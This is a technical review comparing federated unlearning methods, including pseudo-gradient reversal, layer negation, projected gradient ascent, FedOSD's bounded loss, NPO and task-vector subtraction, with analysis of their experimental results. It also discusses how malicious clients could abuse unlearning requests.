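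Mora and colleagues describe PUF as removing the departing client's contributions. The new update, however, is what the client would contribute next, and it depends only on the current global weights, the client's current data and the training settings. Two clients with identical data would send the same update (apart from the random order of batches) even if one had taken part in every round and the other had joined the day before.

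Suppose that the retained client in the one-weight model has trained alone and settled at 2. A new client that prefers 10 registers, then asks to be forgotten before it has sent anything. Its contribution is zero under either definition, $C$ or $D$, and the retrained model is the same as the current one. But its new update is +4, so PUF with a coefficient of 2 would move the weight from 2 to −6. The opposite error occurs when the model has already learned all it can from the client's data. A large network can fit every client's data almost perfectly, which leaves local training little to improve. The new update is then close to zero, and subtracting it changes almost nothing, even though the client's influence may be at its greatest.

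So why should the method work at all? The balance between clients at the end of training supplies a reason. When every client takes part and the global model has stopped moving, the weighted updates cancel. If $p_c$ is the target client's share and $\bar\Delta^r$ is the average update of the retained clients, then

$$p_c\,\Delta^c + (1-p_c)\,\bar\Delta^r = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\eta_u\,\Delta^c = \eta_u\,\frac{1-p_c}{p_c}\,\bar\Delta^r$$

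Subtracting the target client's update is then the same as adding a multiple of the retained clients' update. With ten equal clients and a coefficient of 2, the multiple is 18, so PUF moves the model in the direction it would have taken once the client stopped taking part, but 18 times as far in one step. Influence functions rely on the same balance but use the curvature of the loss to calculate how far to move, whereas PUF uses a coefficient chosen by trial and error.

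This argument assumes that the clients' updates cancel out. If the model is still improving for every client, their updates share a component, and negating one update subtracts some of that shared improvement. If the departing client joined late or participated only occasionally, the updates may not have cancelled in the first place.

Nguyen and Pham object more broadly that unlearning methods are "stateless", meaning that they ignore how a client's influence built up. Mora and colleagues list statelessness among PUF's advantages, because neither clients nor server have to store anything. Nguyen and Pham base their objection on "critical learning periods", stretches of training in which updates have unusually lasting effects. Their own method keeps a summary of each client's past update directions, giving extra weight to rounds in which a measure of the gradients jumps, and uses the summaries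 to choose which retained clients do the recovery training. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, dropping the extra weight lowered accuracy on the retained clients' data from 54.48% to 49.60%, while forget accuracy hardly changed (0.00% and 0.19%). This is decent evidence that timing matters when choosing clients for recovery training. It is weaker evidence against PUF, which they did not test, and it doesn't show how much of a client's influence a fresh update misses.

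Using a gradient from the start of training instead, as the single-gradient unlearning of Thudi and colleagues does, would also leave out the path between the initial and final weights.

Negating an update computed on the target client's data can damage more than what that client taught. Tahir, Tan and Babaagba, in *Can Federated Models be Rectified through Learning Negative Gradients?*, tested a forerunner of PUF on handwritten digits. They merged five clients' local models, then subtracted one of them from the result. Accuracy fell by similar amounts on every client's data. Removing client 1 lowered accuracy from 95.67% to 91.83% on its own digits and from 95.72% to 90.89% on client 3's. Removing client 5 left accuracy at about 72% on all five sets, although the abstract gives 90% as the lowest accuracy. Digits from different writers are alike, so a retrained model would also have scored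 about equally on all five sets, but presumably far above 72%. The subtraction removed general skill at reading digits. PUF subtracts an update instead of a whole model, and lets the retained clients repair the damage afterwards.

### How much PUF removed in the experiments

Mora and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among ten clients, all of which took part in every round. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 rounds. They also fine-tuned for 50 rounds a MiT-B0, a small vision transformer with 3.6 million weights, pretrained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Each client was the target in turn, and the results below are averages over those ten runs.

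The table compares PUF with two other methods that need no stored history of updates. Projected ascent raises the loss on the target client's data while keeping the weights near those of a reference model. NoT reverses the sign of one layer's weights. Each cell gives forget accuracy in per cent, followed by the number of recovery rounds in brackets. Recovery ended as soon as test accuracy passed the retrained model's. "Uneven" means that each client held a skewed selection of categories.

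| Setting | Original | Retrained | Projected ascent | NoT | PUF, special round | PUF, regular round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, even, ResNet-18 | 79.8 | 58.0 | 72.8 (12.1) | 70.5 (6.5) | 62.8 (4.1) | 62.4 (5.2) |
| CIFAR-100, uneven, ResNet-18 | 62.9 | 33.5 | 37.4 (7.0) | 43.3 (12.8) | 35.0 (7.3) | 33.7 (8.0) |
| CIFAR-100, uneven, ResNet-18, ten local passes | 60.8 | 31.6 | 37.3 (4.4) | 42.1 (7.7) | 32.8 (5.4) | 32.5 (6.3) |
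| CIFAR-10, uneven, ResNet-18 | 88.6 | 81.1 | 84.3 (11.5) | 84.3 (16.9) | 82.3 (10.4) | 82.2 (13.1) |
| CIFAR-100, uneven, MiT-B0 | 84.3 | 57.8 | 62.2 (6.9) | 67.9 (15.5) | 60.0 (13.8) | 59.5 (17.0) |

The first row is the most informative because the clients' images are alike and continued training alone does the least to remove a client's contribution. The trace to be removed was 21.8 points. A regular PUF round followed by recovery removed 80% of it, compared with 43% for NoT and 32% for projected ascent. Afterwards, the loss-based membership inference attack still flagged 55.5% of the target client's examples as training data, nearly 7 points more than for the retrained model.

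With uneven data, PUF comes closer to retraining, though the averages slightly overstate how close. In the second row, a regular round ends within 0.3 points of the retrained model on average, but the average absolute difference per client is 2.4 points. PUF must therefore have unlearned too much for some clients and too little for others.

Projected ascent recovers about as fast as PUF in the second row and somewhat faster in the third. With MiT-B0 it recovers much faster, in 6.9 rounds, while PUF takes 13.8 after a special round and 17.0 after a regular one. Projected ascent also forgets less there, ending 4.4 points from the retrained model on average, compared with 2.5 for PUF after a special round and 2.0 after a regular one. Recovering in 17 rounds is only about three times faster than retraining for 50, whereas for the ResNet-18 in the first row, recovery after a regular round was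 more than thirty-eight times faster than retraining. Someone fine-tuning a pretrained model therefore has less to gain from PUF, because retraining already takes fairly few rounds.

#### Two clients leaving at once

PUF handles simultaneous departures by averaging the departing clients' updates. Mora and colleagues tested this on five random pairs of clients, using the uneven division of CIFAR-100. They left out projected ascent because its reference model depends on subtracting one particular client's last update. The cells have the same format as before.

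| Model | Original | Retrained | NoT | PUF, special round | PUF, regular round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.1 | 30.1 | 39.2 (6.6) | 34.1 (3.2) | 31.2 (8.0) |
| MiT-B0 | 84.6 | 54.3 | 69.9 (3.2) | 60.6 (6.0) | 56.6 (16.0) |

The two modes were nearly equal when one client left, but when two leave, the model forgets more after a regular round and takes much longer to recover. The way the formulas weight the updates may explain this. In a special round with two equal clients, each update makes up half the average, so a coefficient of 2 subtracts it once. In a regular round, each update still makes up a tenth of the average, so a coefficient of 20 subtracts it twice. If Mora and colleagues kept their usual coefficients, they were comparing reversals of different strengths. To treat each departing client the same way, an operator would have to raise the special-round coefficient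 in proportion to the number of clients leaving.

#### Prostate scans

The last experiment is the closest to a real federation. The network outlines the prostate in MRI scans from six medical sites, whose equipment and protocols differ. (In the text each site is one client, but the table of settings lists ten clients.) After 500 rounds of training, the original model scored 88.9 on the target client's scans and the retrained one scored 73.3. The score was 76.7 after a special PUF round and 77.4 after NoT, a difference much smaller than the variation between clients. PUF needed 41.8 recovery rounds on average and NoT needed 58.6, also with wide variation. PUF's advantage on these data is therefore mainly speed, though that is uncertain too.

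All of these experiments involve few clients, and the image experiments trained every client from the first round to the last. Under these conditions, a client's next contribution is likely to resemble its earlier ones. The results provide little evidence about a phone that took part in three rounds out of a thousand, or a hospital that joined late, where a new update is most likely to mislead.

### Negating a layer instead of an update

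NoT also works by changing a sign, but it has nothing to do with pseudo-gradients. In the method of Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, in *NoT*, the server multiplies the weights of the model's first layer by −1 and leaves the other layers alone:

$$\theta'_1 = -\theta_1, \qquad \theta'_\ell = \theta_\ell \ \text{ for } \ell > 1$$

The retained clients then train the model as usual. For example, two units in the first layer might produce 3 and −1 for an image before negation. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the next layer normally receives 3 and 0. After negation, the units produce −3 and 1, and the next layer receives 0 and 1. The later layers learned to work with the old pattern, so the model's predictions get worse and the loss jumps. This produces large gradients, so the next rounds of training change the weights a lot.

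Khalil and colleagues argue that negating the first layer is better than randomly scrambling the weights because it keeps what the layer has learned, with the sign reversed. To test this, they froze the negated layer, gave all the other layers new random weights and trained again. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached a test accuracy of 82.32%, the same as retraining from scratch. They also prove that when the activation function has the exact symmetry needed, as tanh does and ReLU does not, the next layer can adapt exactly to the negated one and restore the network's original behaviour. This helps to explain why the model recovers quickly, but it is also a drawback for unlearning, because the behaviour that training can restore includes whatever the target client taught the model.

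The negation does not depend on which client is leaving. The code that accompanies *NoT* takes only a model and a list of layer numbers as input. As Mora and colleagues object, the server gets the same negated model whoever leaves. The final models differ because different clients take part in the recovery training, but only that training can distinguish the target client's influence from everyone else's.

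The two groups' results agree closely for a ResNet-18 on evenly divided CIFAR-100. Khalil and colleagues found that forget accuracy ended 12.1 points above the retrained model's with NoT and 15.3 points above with projected ascent. Mora and colleagues' figures were 12.6 and 14.8. The groups disagree about how much NoT improves on continuing to train without the client. Mora and colleagues found it only slightly better, but in Khalil and colleagues' experiment, continued training alone left forget accuracy at 88.8%, while NoT lowered it to 72.0%. Learning rates may explain the difference, since Khalil and colleagues trained at 0.001 and Mora and colleagues started at 0.1. At the higher rate, ordinary training overwrites old knowledge faster, which leaves less for negation to add.

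NoT did best with a large vision transformer on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. Forget accuracy ended at 50.8%, close to the retrained model's 48.3%, whereas continued training alone left it at 94.2%. NoT used 46% of the communication needed for retraining in this run and 83% in the CIFAR-100 run. These savings are far smaller than in Mora and colleagues' experiments because Khalil and colleagues tuned for the closest match to retraining and allowed as many rounds as the original training had taken. *f-FUM* (2026) has less favourable results. In its backdoor test, NoT finished at 44.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for projected ascent, and in another test the figures were 35.6% and 49.9%.

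NoT works the same way whichever client is leaving, so the target client doesn't have to take part. It can delete its data as soon as it has asked to leave, and it can't sabotage the negation. In one of Khalil and colleagues' tests, 80% of the target client's images carried a backdoor trigger. After NoT, the model's accuracy on that client's falsely labelled data was 15.6%, compared with 15.7% for the retrained model and 23.2% after continued training alone. After projected ascent it was still 62.8%, with very large variation between runs. But in this test NoT used 81% as much communication as retraining from scratch.

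### Relying on the client that is leaving

PUF requires the target client to be reachable, to still hold its data, and to train honestly. It therefore can't remove the contribution of a lost phone or of a company that has shut down its servers. If a person deletes photographs before asking to be forgotten, the last update will reflect only the photographs that remain.

The unlearning coefficient makes a dishonest client more dangerous. Suppose an attacker wants to shift the global weights by some vector $a$. In an ordinary round with ten equal clients, it would have to send $10a$, and the server might notice if it checks the size of updates. In its last round, the attacker can send $-a/2$, which the server doubles and flips in sign, moving the weights by exactly $a$. The attacker need not have contributed anything beforehand, as the example of the newcomer shows.

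An attacker that only wants its backdoor to survive has an even easier task. It can send an update of zero, in which case a special round leaves the model unchanged. Or it can train only on clean data in its last round. The server then receives a plausible-looking update, and negating it removes useful knowledge but leaves the backdoor in place.

Attacks through unlearning requests have worked against other methods. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of several banks that train a credit-rating model together. One bank wants a rival's customer to get a low rating, so it finds the examples in its own data that most affect that customer's prediction, alters their features to resemble the customer's, and asks the server to unlearn the altered features. The server removes more than it should, and the customer's rating changes. Across three datasets, the attack could reach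 an 80% success rate with only 0.3% malicious requests. This figure doesn't apply to PUF because the requests concerned features of individual examples, but PUF shares the weakness that the server acts on information only the departing client can supply.

Chen and colleagues noticed that malicious clients' updates were much larger than normal ones in the early rounds, and propose that the server shrink unusually large updates. In PUF, this would stop only the crudest sabotage. An attacker can move the model with an update a twentieth of the usual size, and one protecting a backdoor prefers a small update anyway. Testing the model on trusted data after the reversal would reveal a general loss of accuracy but not a backdoor whose trigger the operator doesn't know.

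Repeated requests are another risk. *FedUP* (2025) warns that malicious clients might keep triggering unlearning to stop the model from converging, or use it to make the model forget valuable knowledge. With PUF, each request adds a reversal at twenty times a client's normal weight, followed by several rounds of repair, so an operator would at least have to limit who can request unlearning and how often.

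Retained clients can cheat too, which affects every method that includes recovery training. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who stay in the federation and, during unlearning, send updates designed to keep the model close to its poisoned state. These attacks corrupted existing unlearning methods. Their proposed defence estimates each client's update from a stored history and checks the estimate against that client's earlier updates. PUF is appealing because the server doesn't keep such a history, but this also means the server has no earlier updates from the departing client to compare with its last one.

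## Gradient ascent on the departing client's data

Unlike PUF, which reverses one ordinary update, gradient ascent computes a new uphill gradient after every step. For a small batch $b$ of the target client's examples, each step is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta_a \nabla F_c(w;b)$$

where $F_c$ is the loss on the client's data and $\eta_a$ is the learning rate. The target client usually does this work itself, because the server can't see its data. Nobody has to store old updates, but somebody has to decide when to stop.

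### Why the ascent has no natural end

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, which for one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss has a minimum of zero at $p = 1$ but rises without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so gradient ascent has no maximum to converge to.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation*, trace the trouble to the slope of this loss. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$, so at $p = 0.001$ the slope is already 1,000, and they conclude that the gradient explodes. But training doesn't change $p$ directly. A network produces a score for each label, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z$ is the logit of the correct label, then $dp/dz = p(1-p)$, and the chain rule gives

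$$\frac{d(-\log p)}{dz} = -\frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = -(1-p)$$

The $1/p$ cancels in the derivative with respect to the logit. As *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) points out for language models, this derivative stays close to 1 in size even as $p$ falls to zero, so the push on the logit stays bounded but does not vanish.

In ordinary training, the push shrinks as the model learns an example. In ascent, it grows as the model forgets one, from 0.01 when the model knows the example well ($p = 0.99$) to 0.99 when it has forgotten it ($p = 0.01$). The ascent therefore starts slowly and speeds up once most of the forgetting is over.

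Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Negative Preference Optimization* that for logistic regression, a model with a single layer, the distance between the weights and their starting point grows in proportion to the number of ascent steps, provided that the examples overlap little. A network with several layers can diverge faster, because the gradient for one layer is multiplied by the weights of the layers after it, and those weights may be growing too. Any actual explosion probably comes from this and not from the $1/p$.

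A slower ascent would still need a stopping point. It should stop when the model's loss on the target client's data matches the retrained model's loss on the same data. That loss is often low, and gradient ascent continues past it.

### Confining the ascent to a ball

Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, limit how far the weights can go. Their method, the projected ascent that Mora and colleagues compared with PUF, is meant for federations of a few organisations that all take part in every round. The client starts from a reference model, which is the average of the other clients' local models in the last round. It can work this out without seeing those models, because it knows the global average and its own share of it. With $N$ equal clients,

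$$w_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(N\,w_T - w_{T-1}^c\right)$$

In the one-weight model, training had settled at 6. In the last round the target client returned 8 and the retained client returned 4, so the reference is 2 × 6 − 8 = 4, halfway between the current model and the retrained value of 2. With ten clients the reference would be much closer to the current model, differing from it by only a ninth of the target client's last update. The retained clients also started that round from a global model that the target client had helped to train, so the reference still contains most of the contribution that has to be removed.

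The client then climbs its loss, but the weights must stay within a distance $\delta$ of the reference. The permitted region is a ball. If a step ends outside it, the client projects the weights back to the nearest point on the surface:

$$w \leftarrow w_{\text{ref}} + \delta\,\frac{w - w_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert w - w_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

With a radius of 1, ascent in the one-weight model would go from 4 down to 3 and stay there. A radius of 2 would give exactly the retrained value, and a radius of 5 would give −1. The ball keeps the weights finite, but the radius largely determines the result once the ascent reaches the surface.

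Halimi and colleagues set the radius to a third of the average distance between the reference and ten randomly initialised models, because they wanted the result to stay closer to the reference than to a random model. They added two more brakes:

- **Gradient clipping.** The client shortens any gradient longer than 5 to a length of 5.
- **Early stopping.** The client ends the ascent according to the distance between the current weights and its own last local model, using a threshold found by trying values between 2 and 6. As printed, the algorithm stops when this distance falls *below* the threshold. Ascent should be moving away from the client's local model, so the intended test was presumably whether the distance had risen above it.

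The ascent was also short. The client made at most five passes through its data in batches of 1,024, with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. Five passes take about 30 steps for one of ten clients sharing MNIST's 60,000 digits. The server then used the client's model as the new global model, and the retained clients trained it further.

This last arrangement asks for even more trust than PUF does, because the server adopts whatever weights the client returns.

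#### Results after recovery training

Halimi and colleagues divided MNIST, EMNIST (which adds handwritten letters) and CIFAR-10 equally among five or ten clients. In the backdoor test, 66% of the target client's images carried a trigger when there were five clients, and 80% when there were ten. After the ascent and one round of recovery training, the five-client MNIST model classified 95.3% of clean images correctly, and its backdoor success rate was 11.38%. With ten clients, the figures were 96.6% and 12.35%. Retraining needed more than five rounds to do as well in either case. To reach 98.13% accuracy on clean digits, the retained clients sent 167 megabytes of updates, compared with 453 for retraining. On the other datasets, retraining required them to send up to 24 times as much data.

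A second test used honest labels. The target client's images were mirror images, so the federation had to forget an unusual kind of picture instead of a planted rule. With ten clients, the MNIST model scored 95.47% on ordinary digits and 55.57% on mirrored ones after one recovery round. Retraining took more than ten rounds to reach similar figures. The communication savings were smaller, at most 5.8-fold. Halimi and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of this test because a retrained model recognised 71.14% of mirrored photographs anyway, about the same as for ordinary ones. (A lorry facing left looks much like a lorry facing right.)

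These are good results, but they all come from models that the retained clients had already repaired for one to five rounds. One round is a lot of training here. With five clients, each retained client takes about 94 steps on 12,000 clean images.

### What the ascent leaves before any repair

Pan and colleagues measured the model both before and after recovery training to test their own method, FedOSD, which replaces ascent with descent on a different loss and picks an update direction that avoids raising the retained clients' losses. Ten clients trained a model for 2,000 rounds, during which one of them planted a backdoor. That client then asked to leave. Each method had up to 100 rounds for unlearning, and 200 rounds in total including recovery training. The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a different network for each. In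 the even split, every client held a random share of the data. In the uneven splits reported most often, each client held only a fifth or a half of the classes.

One competing method was projected ascent, with the radius set by the same one-third rule. Another was EWC-SGA, which *Graph Federated Unlearning for Privacy Preservation* (2026) describes as ascent with a restriction on the weights that matter most to the remaining clients. The restriction is a penalty, called elastic weight consolidation, that grows as those weights move. It leaves the less important weights freer to change, whereas the ball in projected ascent restricts all weights equally.

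Each cell gives the backdoor success rate followed by accuracy on the retained clients' test data, in per cent, straight after unlearning.

| Data and split | Original | Retrained | EWC-SGA | Projected ascent | FedOSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes each | 99.1 / 85.2 | 0.4 / 76.0 | 0 / 25.5 | 0 / 22.7 | 0 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, even | 89.3 / 89.8 | 0.2 / 84.0 | 10.1 / 12.6 | 10.1 / 10.5 | 0 / 88.4 |
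| CIFAR-10, two classes each | 89.7 / 58.9 | 4.7 / 50.7 | 0 / 19.9 | 0 / 20.2 | 0 / 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10, even | 24.3 / 73.1 | 2.2 / 51.1 | 1.8 / 25.9 | 1.9 / 27.1 | 0 / 69.6 |
| MNIST, even | 81.6 / 98.5 | 0.5 / 98.1 | 1.0 / 92.0 | 0.9 / 94.6 | 0 / 98.2 |

In the first row, projected ascent removes the backdoor completely but also destroys most of the model's accuracy. In the second, the model's accuracy is at the level of chance. The 10.1% backdoor rate there doesn't show whether the trigger still works, because a model guessing among ten labels will pick the attacker's label about a tenth of the time. Pan and colleagues retrained for only 200 rounds, a tenth of the original training, so when FedOSD is more accurate than the retrained model, it is being compared with a model that hadn't finished training.

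#### Why the two sets of results disagree

The data split explains some of the difference. Halimi and colleagues gave the clients equal shares of the same kind of data. Pan and colleagues also found that projected ascent did little harm when MNIST was divided evenly, leaving 94.6% accuracy, but an even split did not prevent the damage to models trained on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10.

The number of steps may matter more. On MNIST, 100 rounds of one pass each in batches of 200 come to 3,000 steps, a hundred times as many as Halimi and colleagues allowed. Pan and colleagues' description of the method mentions the ball but neither clipping nor a stopping rule. If the original 30 steps rarely took the weights as far as the ball's surface, then the small number of steps was protecting the model and the ball was hardly tested. When the ascent runs long enough to reach the surface, the result depends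 on whether a model a third of the way to a random one still performs well. It evidently did for one network on MNIST but not for another on Fashion-MNIST. Pan and colleagues also conclude that nobody can know the right limit in advance.

The time of measurement also differs, and an independent comparison shows how much this matters. In *An Empirical Study of Federated Unlearning*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested projected ascent and recorded accuracy throughout. They used five clients with similar data, one of which had put a trigger in 90% of its images. The cells again give backdoor success rate, then clean accuracy.

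| Stage | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.4 / 99.1 | 98.4 / 76.5 |
| Start of unlearning | 0 / 64.4 | 14.8 / 52.7 |
| End of unlearning | 0 / 39.5 | 0 / 56.7 |
| Start of recovery training | 11.4 / 97.1 | 8.1 / 74.3 |
| End of recovery training | 11.6 / 99.0 | 10.0 / 80.5 |
| Retrained model | 10.1 / 99.1 | 10.1 / 79.6 |

On MNIST the ascent reduced clean accuracy to 39.5%, and recovery training brought it back to 97.1% almost at once. The backdoor had already gone at the start of unlearning, so the later ascent rounds lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 39.5% for no visible gain. Taken alone, the later stages support Halimi and colleagues, while the third row supports Pan and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues write that accuracy stayed high during unlearning, but their own table contradicts this.

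Projected ascent was also the fastest method they tried. On MNIST it took 9.7 seconds, compared with 525 for retraining. But it worked well only when the model was nearly fully trained. When the client that planted the backdoor left after just 20 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate climbed back to nearly 100% during recovery training. Pan and colleagues saw large rebounds even in models trained for 2,000 rounds, so the method can also fail when the client leaves late.

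Nguyen and colleagues also tried having the target client train on its own images with random labels. This is ordinary gradient descent, so the loss it minimizes has a lower bound. At the end of unlearning, the MNIST model still had 98.1% clean accuracy, and its backdoor rate was 13.4%. However, unlearning took 131 seconds, and the method failed to remove the CIFAR-10 backdoor when limited to two rounds.

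#### When recovery training fails to repair the damage

Recovery training doesn't always restore the model's accuracy. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) compared twelve unlearning methods on medical images, giving each five passes of unlearning followed by five recovery rounds. On blood-cell images divided unevenly among twenty clients, accuracy on the retained clients' data ended at 7.3% for plain ascent and 17.7% for projected ascent, compared with 60.4% for the retrained model. With a more even split, the retrained model reached 72.2%, but the two ascent methods stayed at 7.1% and 17.8%.

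On retinal scans, plain ascent ended with 100% accuracy on the target client's own data, even though ascent is supposed to lower that accuracy. The retrained model scored 9.2% on the same data. After ascent, accuracy on the retained data was 33.0% in all three runs. The most likely explanation is that the collapsed model gave every scan the same label, which happened to be the label on all of the target client's scans.

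Outside classification, plain ascent often did not harm the model's performance. In one test of outlining polyps in bowel images, the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one was 0.648 on the retained data, compared with 0.647 for the retrained model. The two models also performed almost equally well at removing noise from CT scans. But in the polyp test, a membership inference attack still scored 0.769 against the model after ascent, where 0.5 is chance. Ascent may therefore have preserved performance partly because it removed little of the client's contribution.

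Chen and Shu advise operators to avoid ascent, and their classification results support that advice for methods used with fixed settings. They gave projected ascent a radius of 10 and did not scale it to the network as Halimi and colleagues had, so the results are weaker evidence of what careful tuning could achieve. Mora and colleagues did tune projected ascent, but they had the opposite problem on evenly divided CIFAR-100, where ascent followed by recovery training removed too little of the client's contribution.

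### A loss whose push fades

Pan and colleagues change the loss instead of fencing in the weights. In FedOSD the target client minimises

$$L = -\log\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)$$

for each example, where $p$ is still the probability of the label in the client's data. This loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when $p = 1$ and falls to 0 as $p$ does, so descending it drives the model away from the client's labels, as ascent does. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $1/(2-p)$. Multiplying by $dp/dz = p(1-p)$ gives the push on the logit:

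$$\frac{dL}{dz} = \frac{p(1-p)}{2-p}$$

This vanishes as $p$ falls to 0. It equals the ascent push, $1-p$, times a weight of $p/(2-p)$. The weight is 1 when the model assigns the label a probability of 1, and it shrinks towards 0 as the model forgets the label.

The 2 is important because without it the loss would be $-\log(1-p)$, and the push on the logit would be $p$. The three versions compare as follows.

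| Probability of the client's label | Ascent | $-\log(1-p/2)$ | $-\log(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.900 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest at the end, while the version without the 2 pushes hardest at the beginning, when a well-trained model assigns high probability to nearly all the client's labels. FedOSD's version pushes weakly at both ends, and its push never exceeds 0.172.

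The model never reaches the minimum of this loss, since $p$ can't be exactly zero with finite weights, but the drift becomes very slow. Suppose an example starts at $p = 0.5$, the other logits stay fixed, and each step lowers the logit by the amount of the push. After 1,000 steps, ascent will have lowered the logit by about 999, while the bounded loss will have lowered it by about 6.2.

Two ablations by Pan and colleagues, each changing only one part of FedOSD, support this. Each client held half of the classes, and the figures are percentage accuracy on the retained clients' data immediately after unlearning.

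| Loss used by the target client | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-p/2)$, as in FedOSD | 80.6 | 60.2 | 39.9 |
| Cross-entropy, with gradient ascent | 16.3 | 22.4 | 1.4 |
| $-\log(1-p)$ | 11.0 | 10.8 | 1.1 |

This is stronger evidence against plain ascent than the comparison between whole methods, because only the loss changed. The unbounded loss damaged the model even with FedOSD's choice of update direction.

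The bounded loss still has its minimum in the wrong place, because it is lowest when the model gives no probability to the target client's labels. That is nearly right for a backdoor, but for an honest client it means over-forgetting. Pan and colleagues judged removal by backdoors, so their experiments could not reveal the over-forgetting.

### The same problem in language models

Researchers who remove text from language models have met the same failure and found a similar remedy. Language models also train on cross-entropy, applied to the next word or part of a word, and gradient ascent on unwanted text was an early way to make them forget it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on all the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. When they used ascent to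 remove 1% of the data, the model came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. When they tried to remove 5% or 10%, it never came close enough to pass their statistical test. The best time to stop varied from case to case, with no pattern they could find.

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the probability $\pi$ that the model now gives to an unwanted answer with the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that it gave before unlearning. The loss for each answer is

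$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

and its gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

The weight $W$ starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely, much like the weight in FedOSD. A larger $\beta$ makes it fall sooner. Once an answer is a hundred times less likely than before, $W$ is about 0.02 if $\beta = 1$ but 0.77 if $\beta = 0.1$, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes plain ascent. In the logistic regression where ascent moved the weights in proportion to the number of steps, Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

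On TOFU, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retained data passed the test for forgetting 10% of the data while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With more weight on the retained data, it also passed the test for forgetting 90%.

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) confirms the verdict on plain ascent, which made the loss on retained text explode within tens of steps and reduced the model's utility score to zero. The paper leaves ascent out of its panel of 14 methods because it doesn't consider it a real method. Opinion is less settled on NPO, which *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes as a stabilised form of ascent. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) counts NPO among the ascent methods and blames both NPO and plain ascent for serious loss of ability and for models that falsely answer "I don't know".

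According to *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), practical methods usually pair NPO with a term that preserves performance on retained data. The owner of a language model can compute this term if it still has that data. In a federation, the target client has only its own data, so the retained clients must either take part in the unlearning, as in FedOSD, or repair the model afterwards.

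## Subtracting a task vector

Fine-tuning a model outside the federation, on the target client's data alone, changes its weights in a way that reflects those data. The server can then subtract this change from the federated model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called such a change a task vector and showed that adding or subtracting task vectors could edit a model. They worked with large pretrained models in a centralized setting, and other researchers later applied the idea to federated learning.

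### The original procedure

To make a model forget a task, Ilharco and colleagues take three steps.

1. They copy the pretrained weights $w_0$ and fine-tune the copy on examples of the task, which gives weights $w^*$.
2. They compute the task vector $\tau = w^* - w_0$.
3. They subtract a multiple of it from the pretrained weights:

$$w' = w_0 - \lambda\tau$$

Fine-tuning makes the copy better at the unwanted task, and subtracting the task vector moves the original model in the opposite direction. Trials on held-out data determine the unlearning coefficient $\lambda$. As with PUF, all the training is ordinary gradient descent, so the vector stays finite.

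They tried this on CLIP, a family of models that match images to text descriptions, so they can label new kinds of images without any extra layers. The eight target tasks included recognising cars, digits and satellite photographs, and the control task was ImageNet. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting task vector. The table gives their figures for the largest CLIP model and GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

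| Model | Target tasks, accuracy (%) | ImageNet, accuracy (%) | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 64.8 | 75.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0 | 72.6 | 57 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector subtracted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent severely degraded both models. The random vector had the same size as the task vector in each layer but hardly affected the target tasks, so the direction of the subtraction matters. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later uses of subtraction, including reducing social bias and hallucination.

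These experiments removed an ability, not a contribution. The CLIP model had not been fine-tuned on the target tasks before the subtraction, so there was no fine-tuning to undo, and accuracy fell far below its starting point of 64.8%. If the model had been fine-tuned on a single dataset, subtracting the task vector with $\lambda = 1$ would restore $w_0$ exactly, which is also the model that retraining without that dataset would give. With several datasets, subtracting one task vector no longer gives exactly the retrained model.

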